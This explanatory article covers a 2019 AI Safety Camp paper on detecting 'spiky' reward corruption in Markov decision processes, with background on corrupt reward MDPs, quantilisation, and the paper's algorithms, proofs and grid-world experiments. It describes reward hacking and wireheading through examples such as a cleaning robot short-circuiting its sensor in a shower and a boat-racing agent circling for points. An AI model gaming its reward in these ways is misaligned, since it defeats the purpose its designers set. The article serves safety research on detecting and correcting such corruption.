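# Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes: a 2018–2019 AI Safety Camp project

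## The corrupt reward problem as it stood in 2017

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) gives a procedure for finding the situations in which a learning agent receives a false reward. The procedure assumes that true rewards change gradually between similar situations, while false ones differ sharply from those nearby. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the agent still learns the best behaviour, and it reports tests of the procedure on two small grid worlds. The project extends a 2017 theory of faulty rewards, whose central result is that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about the faults.

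### Rewards, policies and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over time. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto's textbook describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

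*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot. Suppose its job is to keep the house clean and a sensor supplies its reward. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The true reward is what the designers want maximised, and in the shower it is low, perhaps 0. The observed reward is what the robot receives, which in the shower is 1. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only from the observed reward, so the robot ends up in the shower and the house stays dirty.

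Regret measures how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. If the best policy for this house earns a true reward of 0.8 per step, a robot that spends 100 steps in the shower earning nothing has a regret of 80. In symbols, let G(μ, π) be the expected total true reward of policy π in environment μ over t steps. The regret of π is the largest G(μ, π′) for any policy π′, minus G(μ, π). Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any environment of a given class. They restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so average regret per step also lies in that range, where 0 means the agent does as well as one that knew everything from the start.

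### Corrupt reward MDPs

Everitt and colleagues describe the shower formally by adding a corruption function C to the MDP, which makes it a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. C takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward, C(s, R(s)). It returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in a kitchen where the sensor works. A state is corrupt if its observed and true rewards differ.

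Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with noisy rewards, because random errors average out over many visits. Corruption is harder to handle because the error is the same on every visit, so the robot's reward reading in the shower stays wrong however many times it returns.

The definition does not depend on the source of the error, so it covers cases in which no component has failed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game computed the score correctly, but the score was a poor stand-in for winning the race. A CRMDP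 represents this mismatch as a corruption function that raises the observed reward on the loop. It represents wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward channel, as a set of states where the observed reward is very different from the true one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had grouped such cases as reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour that meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose. The paper traced reward hacking to several causes, including imperfect sensors, software bugs, and measures that stop tracking success when heavily optimised. The CRMDP represents all of these with one function. It assumes that this function never changes and that the agent always knows which state it is in, so it does not fit well when an agent rebuilds its own reward circuit or blinds the sensors that tell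 it where it is. Everitt and colleagues listed both cases as open questions, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later analysed tampering separately.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a small test world in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered. They ask how the agent could know that the bucket is a trick rather than an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler. The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that, in general, it could not. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

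The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If an environment μ has true reward R and corruption function C, its mirror μ⁻ has the same states and transitions, but the true reward of each state s is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror is therefore C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)), the same as in μ. An agent cannot tell the two environments apart however much experience it has, and a given policy behaves identically in both.

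What the policy earns is another matter. The two true rewards of a state add up to 1, so over t steps

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.

Let M be the most that any policy can earn in μ, and m the least. Whatever earns least in μ earns most in the mirror, so the most that any policy can earn there is t − m. The regret of π in μ is M − G(μ, π). Its regret in the mirror is (t − m) − (t − G(μ, π)), or G(μ, π) − m. These two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in μ, choosing the μ for which it is largest gives the theorem. (The published definition of G counts rewards from step 0 and the published proof from step 1, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

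For example, a robot in a two-room house observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be right, or both may be wrong, with a true reward of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, so its worst-case average regret is at least ½. Choosing a room by coin toss at every step achieves this minimum.

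Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising. If there are no limits on how the reward may be corrupted, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem is useful because it shows that some assumption about corruption is unavoidable, though it leaves open which one to make.

### When only a few states are corrupt

They chose to limit how many states can be corrupt. The designers have made sure that some states are safe, meaning that observed and true reward agree there. For example, these might be states where the robot is back in the laboratory that built it. The other states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. They also considered assuming that observed reward is always close to true reward, but rejected this because the shower, boat race and wireheading examples all violate it.

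Limited corruption is not enough, even in an environment that is otherwise easy. Everitt and colleagues let the agent reach any state from any other and stay in any state. They also assume that good states are plentiful, in the sense that for any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of the risky states therefore have a true reward of ½ or more.

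The agent they put in this environment maximises the true reward it expects, rather than the reward it observes. It starts with a probability for each environment in the class and treats observed rewards as evidence. If it concluded that the shower was corrupt, it would stay out. Yet for some classes of environment that meet all the assumptions, its long-run average regret is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states, which is no better than the regret of an agent that simply maximises observed reward.

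Suppose an agent can move from any of n risky states to any other in one step, the possible rewards run in equal steps from 1/n to 1, and at most two states are corrupt. The agent visits every state and settles on a favourite. The same observations could come from an environment in which the favourite has a true reward of 1/n and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this environment because only two of its states are corrupt. (If the favourite is itself the state with the lowest observed reward, that observation may be correct, in which case the agent has again picked the worst state.) The agent cannot tell this environment from the one it believes it is in, so it stays with its favourite for ever and earns 1/n per step where it could have earned 1. With ten risky states, the average regret is 0.9.

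This result shows that bad classes exist, but not that every class with limited corruption is bad. It also requires that the agent's initial beliefs lead it to strictly prefer one state in at least one environment of the class, which nearly all initial beliefs do. In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues state the bound using the number of all states instead of the number of risky states, but the proof in the long version supports using the number of risky states. The agent fails because it has too little data, and better reasoning about the same data would not help.

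### Decoupled feedback

One remedy is to give the agent more data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so its only information about the shower comes from the sensor that the shower breaks. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. Formally, an agent in state s receives a randomly drawn state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′, which may be blank if s′ is not observable from s. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is any good.

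Several existing proposals have this property to some degree. The agent may infer what is valuable from an expert's actions (inverse reinforcement learning), from stories, or from occasional careful evaluations by a human supervisor. The last is a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Amodei and colleagues had described as a setting where the agent sees its reward only a small part of the time.

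A corrupt state is now one *from which* readings may be wrong, and there are again at most q of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if each state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Among 2q + 1 readings, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are correct and form a majority. Once the agent knows the true rewards, the problem is an ordinary one, and the average regret of the agent that did badly above now shrinks to zero. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected every reading from every state, which gives a very loose bound on the expected time. For a 5 × 5 grid with five moves, the bound is roughly 76 quadrillion steps, though a real random walk would need a minute fraction of that.

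Their smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, with rewards of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Rewards of (s₁, s₂) as read from s₁ | As read from s₂ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same answer from both states. That answer could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the agent knows they are not, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1. The ordinary agent has one reading for each state, and either might be wrong. It can rule out only (1, 0), which would require two errors. The decoupled agent is slightly lucky that its two readings agree, because there would have been no majority if they had disagreed. The theorem does not cover this example, since it requires more than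 2q observers and here there are only two, with q equal to 1.

The assumption suits faulty sensors much better than faulty judges. A short circuit in the shower depends on where the robot is, not on which room it is asking about. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will say so in every room, so a vote among the rooms confirms the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that such cases need other assumptions. They consider it plausible that stories and supervisor evaluations can meet the theorem's conditions, but note that an expert's actions provide information only about states within easy reach, which may be too few.

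### Quantilisation

The other remedy, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that researches the safety of advanced AI, needs no extra data and makes the agent optimise less aggressively. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 10 percent of a reference set of actions, such as those a person might take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. Its expected harm is then at most ten times that of picking at random from the whole set, so disastrous actions that are rare in the reference set stay fairly rare.

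Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states. Their agent wanders until it has visited every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one at random, and stays there. At most q states on the list are corrupt, and at worst these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. If the list has L states, the agent can therefore expect at least δ(1 − q/L) per step. Because good states are plentiful, L is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the number of states. A high δ makes the sound states on the list more valuable but shortens the list, which gives the corrupt ones more weight. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and with it the average regret is at most

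1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. Because the bound depends on the square root of the corrupt fraction, it rises quickly, to 0.19 at 1 percent and 0.36 at 4 percent.

The quantiliser helps because it randomises over states rather than actions. Many learning algorithms take occasional random actions, but Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which only one of many actions leads to the sound state and all the rest lead to the corrupt one. Random actions there nearly always lead to the corrupt state. The quantiliser chooses between the two states with equal probability, so it ends up in the sound one half the time.

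They tested this on a grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0), goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, collected an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. A quantiliser with δ = 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected, because it makes one random choice and keeps to it. With only one goal tile, the true reward fell to 0.05 at δ = 0.8, against 0.38 at δ = 0.2. The simple definition does not explain this difference, since both thresholds admit the same two tiles and an even choice between them should earn about 0.45. The guarantee does not apply to this grid anyway, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

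The guarantee also requires that the agent can stay in a good state for ever, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely possible outside toy problems. They give a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is often much weaker.

The most common kind of agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, so it cannot use decoupled feedback. Quantilisation works with the ordinary reward signal but does not identify which states are corrupt, so the agent still runs some risk of entering one, even when the reward there is obviously false. The 2017 results left open whether such an agent could do better under some other assumption about how true and false rewards differ.

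## The 2018 camp project and its definition of spiky corruption

Mancuso and colleagues propose one such assumption, that true rewards are smooth and false ones stand out as spikes. An agent can therefore check each reward against those of similar states, without decoupled feedback.

The project began at the second AI Safety Camp, where people new to AI safety research work on open problems in small teams. The camp advertised seven weeks of online preparation, followed by ten days together to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. According to the camp's statistics, 27 participants in 10 teams met at Loutí, near Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018. The 21 who filled in the feedback form gave the ten days an average of 4.48 out of 5 and the preparation 3.33. One of them said that doing mathematics over the internet is hard.

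Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh made up the "Corrupt Reward MDPs" team. AI Safety Camp lists a paper and a code repository, *safe grid agents*, as their outputs. The repository has a place for agents that learn by querying a stronger agent and estimate how likely each state is to be corrupt. This approach is close to the semi-supervised remedy that Everitt and colleagues had discussed, whereas the paper relies on smoothness. The team presented the paper at an AI safety workshop in Macao on 11–12 August 2019, part of the AI conference IJCAI. It is paper 28 in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, edited by Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019) as volume 2419 of the online series CEUR.

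### Where the idea came from

The team drew on three other lines of research. One concerns noisy labels, where a program learns from examples that are sometimes labelled wrongly. Suppose a few photographs of cats in a large collection are labelled "dog". Each probably resembles many photographs labelled "cat", so a program that compares similar photographs can correct the error. This works much less well if the wrong labels cluster together, because similar photographs then share the same error.

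The mathematical form resembles individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2012. Their definition requires a decision-maker, such as a bank, to treat similar people similarly. The difference in how the bank treats two applicants cannot exceed the distance between them, measured by how much they differ in relevant ways. Replacing applicants with states and treatment with reward gives the condition that Mancuso and colleagues place on the true reward.

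Researchers who study safe exploration, or how an agent can learn without entering dangerous states, had already made similar assumptions about MDPs. For example, if the slope of the ground changes gradually, a rover can estimate from the ground it has measured whether the next patch is too steep. The camp project instead uses smoothness to find errors in what the agent has already observed.

### The definition

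Let R(s) be the true reward of state s, and R̂(s) the observed reward. The definition also requires a metric d, which gives the distance between any two states. This distance is the same in both directions and is zero only between a state and itself, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Two states violate the Lipschitz condition if their rewards differ by more than the distance between them. If the distance between the kitchen and the hall is 1, rewards of 3 and 3.5 satisfy the condition, but rewards of 3 and 8 violate it.

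If true rewards always meet the condition, a violation shows that at least one of the two observed rewards is false, but it does not show which. The definition therefore also uses a Lipschitz violation measure, V_A(s), which scores how badly the observed reward of s breaks the condition against the states in a set A. For a given metric and measure, being spiky comes to three conditions:

1. The true reward is smooth. For all states s and s′, |R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).
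2. Every corrupt state clashes with a sound one. For each corrupt state c there is a sound state s such that |R̂(c) − R̂(s)| > d(c, s).
3. Corrupt states clash more than sound states do. For every corrupt c and sound s in A, V_A(c) > V_A(s), where A is any set of states that includes all the sound ones.

Mancuso and colleagues offer two measures. NLV counts the violations, and TLV adds up their sizes:

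NLV_A(s) = the number of states s′ in A for which |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| > d(s, s′)

TLV_A(s) = Σ max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′)), summed over all s′ in A

The published formula for TLV has "min" where it needs "max". With "min", no state could ever score above zero.

An environment can be spiky under one measure and not the other. Imagine five states on a line at positions 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, all with a true reward of 0. The states at positions 1 and 5 are corrupt and show a reward of 3. Each corrupt state clashes with the middle state and with the end state next to it, so its NLV is 2. The uncorrupted middle state clashes with both corrupt states, so its NLV is also 2, and NLV cannot distinguish it from them. TLV can, because the clashes with the end states are larger than those with the middle state. Each corrupt state has a TLV of 3, while the middle state has a TLV of 2.

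### Finding the corrupt states

Algorithm 1 in the paper takes the observed reward of every state and returns a list of those it judges corrupt. It works as follows:

1. Let A be the set of all states, and start with an empty list.
2. Compute V_A(s) for every state s in A.
3. If every score is zero, stop and return the list.
4. Otherwise, move the state with the highest score from A to the list, and go back to step 2.

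In a spiky CRMDP, the list contains all the corrupt states and no others (Proposition 1). At the start, the algorithm has removed no states. As long as it has removed no sound states, any corrupt state left in A clashes with a sound state that is also in A, so the corrupt state's score is above zero and the algorithm continues. Corrupt states score higher than sound ones, so the next state it removes is also corrupt. Because the number of states is finite, the algorithm eventually removes all the corrupt ones. The rewards left in A are then all true rewards, which never violate the Lipschitz condition, so every score is zero and the algorithm stops.

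This argument also requires a state's score to be zero exactly when the state violates the condition with no state in A. The three conditions do not guarantee this. If we added 1 to every NLV score, corrupt states would still score higher than sound ones, but no score would be zero, so the algorithm would remove every state. NLV and the corrected TLV both have the required property, so the gap affects only the general statement.

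The conditions are also stricter than the algorithm requires. The algorithm works as long as the highest-scoring state at each stage is corrupt, but the definition requires every corrupt state to outscore every sound one. Suppose there are 21 states in a row, numbered 0 to 20, with a true reward of 0 everywhere. State 5 shows a reward of 100 and state 15 shows 3. Under TLV, state 15 scores 93, but state 4, which is sound, scores 99 because it is next to state 5. The environment is therefore not spiky under this measure. The algorithm still succeeds because it removes state 5 first, after which state 15 scores 6 and no sound state scores more than 2.

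### The Corners grid

Corners, one of the paper's two test worlds, is a 5 × 5 grid with the goal in one corner and the agent's starting cell in the opposite corner. With rows and columns numbered from the goal at (0, 0), a cell's true reward is 10 minus the larger of its row and column numbers. It falls from 10 at the goal to 6 along the two far edges. The other two corners are corrupt: their true reward is 6, but their observed reward is 11, higher than the goal's. Distance is measured as Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. One step changes the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward meets the Lipschitz condition.

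Each entry below gives a cell's observed reward, followed in brackets by its number of violations (NLV).

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (1) | 7 (1) | 11 (8) |
| Row 1 | 9 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Row 2 | 8 (1) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Row 3 | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) |
| Row 4 | 11 (8) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (2) |

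Each corrupt corner has eight violations, all with sound cells. For example, the corner at (0, 4) shows 11 and the cell below it shows 6, a difference of 5 over a distance of 1. The two corrupt corners show the same reward, so there is no violation between them. The starting cell at (4, 4) is four steps from both corners, and its reward differs from theirs by 5, so it has two violations. Fourteen other sound cells have one violation each, and eight have none.

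Simply flagging every cell that has a violation would catch both corrupt corners, but it would also flag 15 of the 23 sound cells. Algorithm 1 avoids this by removing the worst cell first. Once it removes one corrupt corner, the violations that corner caused disappear, and the starting cell's count drops to 1. The other corner still has 8, so the algorithm removes it next. No violations remain, and the algorithm stops with no sound cell on its list. TLV gives the same result by a wider margin, since each corrupt corner scores 17 and no sound cell scores more than 4.

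### Why the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply

Smoothness alone does not rule out the mirror-image environments that the No Free Lunch theorem relies on. Turning a reward function upside down does not change the size of the reward difference between any two states, so the mirrored reward is exactly as smooth as the original.

Mirroring the true rewards changes which states are corrupt. In the Corners grid, subtracting each true reward from 17 mirrors the rewards and keeps them between 6 and 11. The goal now has a true reward of 7 but still shows 10, so it is corrupt, as are the other 22 cells that used to be sound. The two corners that used to be corrupt now have a true reward of 11, which matches what they show, so they are the only sound cells. The mirrored grid is not spiky, because the 23 corrupt cells would each need more violations than the two sound corners. The observed rewards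 haven't changed, so each corner still has eight violations and no other cell has more than two.

The same holds more generally. Algorithm 1 uses only the observed rewards, the metric and the violation measure, and in any spiky environment it finds exactly the corrupt states. Two spiky environments that agree on all three inputs must therefore have the same corrupt states. A sound state stays sound in the mirror only if its true reward is the midpoint of the reflection (½ when rewards run from 0 to 1). An environment and its mirror therefore cannot both be spiky unless every sound state has that reward.

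The agent cannot tell from its observations whether it is in the spiky member of the pair. If the mirrored Corners grid were the real one, the algorithm would discard the only two cells whose observed rewards were correct. The designers have to assume that the corruption is spiky, based on what they know about the task and its likely faults.

### Where the assumption fails

The algorithm does badly on the many reinforcement learning tasks that give a reward only for success. If the same 5 × 5 grid has a reward of 10 at the goal, 0 everywhere else and no corruption, the goal clashes with all 24 other cells, because none is more than eight steps away. Each of those cells clashes only with the goal, so the algorithm flags the goal as corrupt and stops, discarding the only reward in the environment. Proposition 1 does not apply because the true reward breaks the smoothness condition. Counting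 each step as a distance of 10 would stop the algorithm from flagging the goal, but it would then also miss a false reward of 10 anywhere else.

The method also needs enough sound states near each corrupt one. If two states clash only with each other, both measures give them equal scores, and the algorithm can't determine which is corrupt. For an environment to be spiky under either measure, each corrupt state must clash with at least two sound states. Larger patches of corruption can cause the algorithm to remove sound states instead of corrupt ones. For example, suppose a corridor has ten cells whose true reward is 0, but only the first three show 0 and the other seven show 10. Each sound cell clashes with all seven corrupt cells, so it has seven violations, while each corrupt cell has only three. The algorithm therefore removes the three sound cells and keeps the seven corrupt ones.

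False rewards that rise and fall gently cause no violations. If the true reward is 0 along a corridor of seven cells and the observed rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, then five cells are corrupt and the algorithm finds none of them. A short circuit in one spot, like the one in the robot's shower, could well produce a spike. A supervisor who overrates a whole family of similar behaviours would produce something closer to the gradual rise and fall in the corridor. The boat race is also a hard case, because the boat hit ordinary targets over and over, so its individual rewards may not have looked unusual.

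Finally, the designers must supply the metric, and its scale must suit the rewards. If each step in the Corners grid counted as a distance of k instead of 1, the method would work for values of k from 1 up to, but not including, 4. If k were below 1, neighbouring sound cells would clash with each other, and the algorithm would go on to flag sound cells after removing the corrupt corners. If k were at least 4 but less than 5, each corrupt corner would clash with just one cell, and their scores would tie. At 5 and above, there would be no violations. The working range is fairly wide, but to choose a value within it, the designers must know how quickly the true reward can change from one state to the next.

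Counting steps is a natural way to measure distance on a grid, but it is much less clear what to use for an agent that sees the world through a camera. Two images may differ in only a few pixels even though one shows a ball just over the goal line and the other shows it just short. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty with fairness, since their definition also assumes a metric for how similar people are.

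## Learning despite corruption: the 2019 guarantees and experiments

Once an agent knows which states are corrupt, it needs a reward to replace the false one. Mancuso and colleagues again rely on smoothness. The true reward of a corrupt state must be close to the rewards of nearby uncorrupted states, so each uncorrupted state sets an upper and a lower bound on it.

### The Lipschitz bounds

Suppose a corrupt state c is at distance d(c, s) from a sound state s. By the Lipschitz condition, the true reward of c lies between R(s) − d(c, s) and R(s) + d(c, s). Every sound state gives a range of this kind, and the true reward must lie in all of them. The lower Lipschitz bound L(c) is therefore the highest of the bottom ends, and the upper bound U(c) is the lowest of the top ends:

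L(c) = max [R(s) − d(c, s)], taken over all sound states s

U(c) = min [R(s) + d(c, s)], taken over all sound states s

For the corrupt corner at (0, 4) in the Corners grid, four of the 23 sound cells give these ranges:

| Sound cell | Reward | Distance from the corner | Reward − distance | Reward + distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| (1, 4) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| (0, 0), the goal | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
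| (4, 4), the start | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The lower bound is 6 and the upper bound is 7, and none of the other 19 cells narrows the range further. The corner's true reward is 6, so here the lower bound is exact. The observed reward of 11 is far above the range.

### A limit on regret

The agent can now train on a repaired reward, which is the observed reward in sound states and L(c) in corrupt ones. Proposition 2 in the paper limits the regret of π_L, the best policy for this repaired reward, to the gap between the two bounds, U(c) − L(c), summed over visits to corrupt states.

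To see why, compare π_L with the true optimal policy, π*. The repaired reward may undervalue π*, but by no more than the gap at each corrupt state π* visits. It never overvalues π_L, because the lower bound is never above the true reward. So π_L's true return is at least as high as π*'s return under the repaired reward, which is below π*'s true return by at most the sum of those gaps.

In Corners, the gap is 1 at each corrupt corner, but the best policy visits neither, so the regret is zero. A designer who doesn't know the best policy has to allow for the possibility that it spends as long as possible in corrupt states. The totals reported in the paper are consistent with episodes of eight steps, where an episode is one attempt from the starting cell. An agent can reach a corner on the fourth step and stay there through the eighth, which makes five visits and a bound of 5.

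According to the abstract, the paper fully characterizes the regret bound of a spiky CRMDP, but the text describes the bound as not very useful as theory. That seems right, because the size of the bound depends on where the sound states are. A sound state at distance d guarantees a gap of at most 2d, so the limit is strong next to a sound state and weak deep inside a corrupt region.

### Choosing what to ask a supervisor

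Mancuso and colleagues see a more practical use for the bound. If the agent can occasionally ask a supervisor for the true reward of a state, the bound can help it choose which state to ask about.

An agent in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, might trust only the two end cells, both with a reward of 0. The gap is 2 in the cells next to the ends and 10 in the middle cell, and the nine gaps add up to 50. If the agent asks about cell 1 and learns that its reward is 0, the total falls to 40. If it instead learns that the middle cell's reward is 0, the total falls to 24, because that answer also narrows the gaps for the cells on both sides.

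A wide gap does not always make a question worth asking. In Corners the only gaps are at the two corrupt corners, so under a rule based only on gaps, the agent would ask about one of them. The answer could not change what the agent should do, because even if the corner were worth 7, going there and staying would earn 53 over eight steps, while the best route to the goal earns 64.

David Lindner, one of the camp team, later worked on this problem with Turchetta and other colleagues in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper considers an agent that can learn about rewards only by asking an expert, and should ask as few questions as it can. Its example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot has time for only four moves, and two routes could be the best. Both routes collect the cherry and neither collects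 the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and draws several from it. It finds a good policy for each, picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the expert the question expected to reveal most about that difference. In one version, the distribution is a Gaussian process, in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. This is a softer form of smoothness than the Lipschitz condition because it makes a sudden jump unlikely but not impossible. That version also treats the expert's answers as correct apart from random noise, so an expert who was consistently wrong about a state would mislead it.

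### When the lower bound is enough

Proposition 3 gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower case. If some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, training on the lower bound produces an optimal policy.

Write G(π) for the expected total true reward of a policy and G_L(π) for its expected total under the repaired reward. Let π* be an optimal policy that avoids the corrupt states, and let π_L again be the best policy for the repaired reward. Then

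G(π_L) ≥ G_L(π_L) ≥ G_L(π*) = G(π*).

The first step holds because the repaired reward is never higher than the true one. The second step holds because no policy does better than π_L on the repaired reward. The last two quantities are equal because π* visits only sound states, where the repaired and true rewards agree. So π_L earns at least as much true reward as the best policy, and it cannot earn more.

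The proof requires only that the replacement reward is never too high. A reward of −1,000 in every corrupt state would work equally well, and the agent would avoid those states. The Lipschitz bound becomes useful when the best route runs through a corrupt state, because a huge penalty would drive the agent off that route.

Designers may not know whether the condition of Proposition 3 holds, since it concerns a policy they have not yet found. They can use the upper bounds for a test based on a similar argument. If the best policy for the upper bounds never enters a corrupt state, it is also optimal for the true reward, because no policy's true value exceeds its value under the upper bounds. Corners passes this test, since 53 is less than 64.

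### Learning one episode at a time

So far the agent has needed the observed reward of every state before it could start. Algorithm 2 removes this requirement by combining detection with learning. It repeats four steps:

1. Run an episode with the current policy, and record the states visited and the rewards observed.
2. Apply Algorithm 1 to the visited states, to separate the corrupt ones from the sound ones.
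3. Replace the reward of each corrupt state with its lower bound, calculated from the sound states found so far.
4. Give the repaired episode to an ordinary learning algorithm, which updates the policy.

Because the method changes only the rewards, it works with any common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The original third condition of spikiness compares scores in sets that contain every sound state. It is too weak because an episode may cover only a small part of the environment. For example, if an episode began at (1, 4), moved into the corrupt corner above, and ended there, each of the two cells would have one violation. The algorithm could not tell which was corrupt, even though the grid as a whole is spiky. The replacement, condition 3′, therefore requires corrupt states to score higher than sound ones among the states of a single trajectory.

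Longer episodes from the usual starting cell avoid this tie. An agent in Corners needs four steps to reach a corrupt corner and cannot reach both corners in eight. On any such trajectory the corner has at least three violations, while no sound cell has more than one.

The estimates start out pessimistic because the lower bound is a maximum over known sound states, which can rise but not fall as the agent finds more of them. Suppose that in its first episode the agent moves straight up the edge from (4, 4) to the corner at (0, 4). It passes three cells that each have a reward of 6, and the nearest is one step from the corner, so its first estimate for the corner is 6 − 1 = 5. Once it also visits a sound cell in the top row, such as (0, 3) with its reward of 7, the estimate rises to 6 and stays there.

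This early pessimism does no harm in Corners. The proof of Proposition 3 works for any replacement value that is not too high, so the best policy for the repaired reward is already optimal for the true reward when the estimate is 5. In an environment where the best route crosses a corrupt state, a low early estimate could make the agent avoid that route for a time, and the two propositions do not establish how quickly the agent would recover.

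### The experiments

Mancuso and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on Corners and a second grid called OnTheWay, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. For comparison, they also trained PPO on the true reward, which an agent in a corrupt environment would not have.

Plain PPO, trained on the corrupt reward, earned an observed reward of 73 in Corners but a true reward of only 48. These are the totals for an agent that walks up the edge, collecting 6 three times, and then spends five steps in a corner where the observed reward is 11 but the true reward is 6. No cell has a true reward below 6, so 48 is the lowest total possible in eight steps.

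With Algorithm 2, PPO earned the optimal true reward of 64 in both grids. The best route zigzags along the diagonal from start to goal and collects rewards of 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10.

Learning took longer than it did with the true reward:

| Grid | Episodes with the true reward | Episodes with Algorithm 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 31,410 | 57,000 | 1.81 |
| OnTheWay | 45,310 | 94,380 | 2.08 |

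The paper warns that these figures are noisy and does not report how many runs produced them. Everitt and colleagues had averaged the results of their similarly small grid test over 100 runs of a million steps each.

### What OnTheWay must look like

In OnTheWay, the corrupt cells are the two inner cells at (1, 2) and (2, 1). The paper's figure gives both a true reward of 6, which cannot be right, because each is next to (1, 1), which has a reward of 9, and the Lipschitz condition does not allow neighbours to differ by 3. The paper's rule is that reward falls with distance from the goal, which gives both cells a true reward of 8.

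The reported results also suggest that the two cells are worth 8. If they were worth 6, the best possible total would be 62, less than the 64 the agent earned in the table. The bounds also leave 8 as the only possible value, because the neighbour worth 9 sets a lower bound of 8 and a neighbour worth 7 on the other side sets an upper bound of 8.

With this correction, OnTheWay is a more interesting test than Corners. Every route that earns 64 passes through one of the two corrupt cells on its fifth step, so Proposition 3 does not apply, but Proposition 2 still does. Because the two bounds coincide, Proposition 2 guarantees zero regret once the agent has found the neighbouring cells. An agent that only avoided corrupt states would have to go round the edge and could earn at most 61. The agent gains the three extra points by estimating the missing reward as well as detecting the false one.

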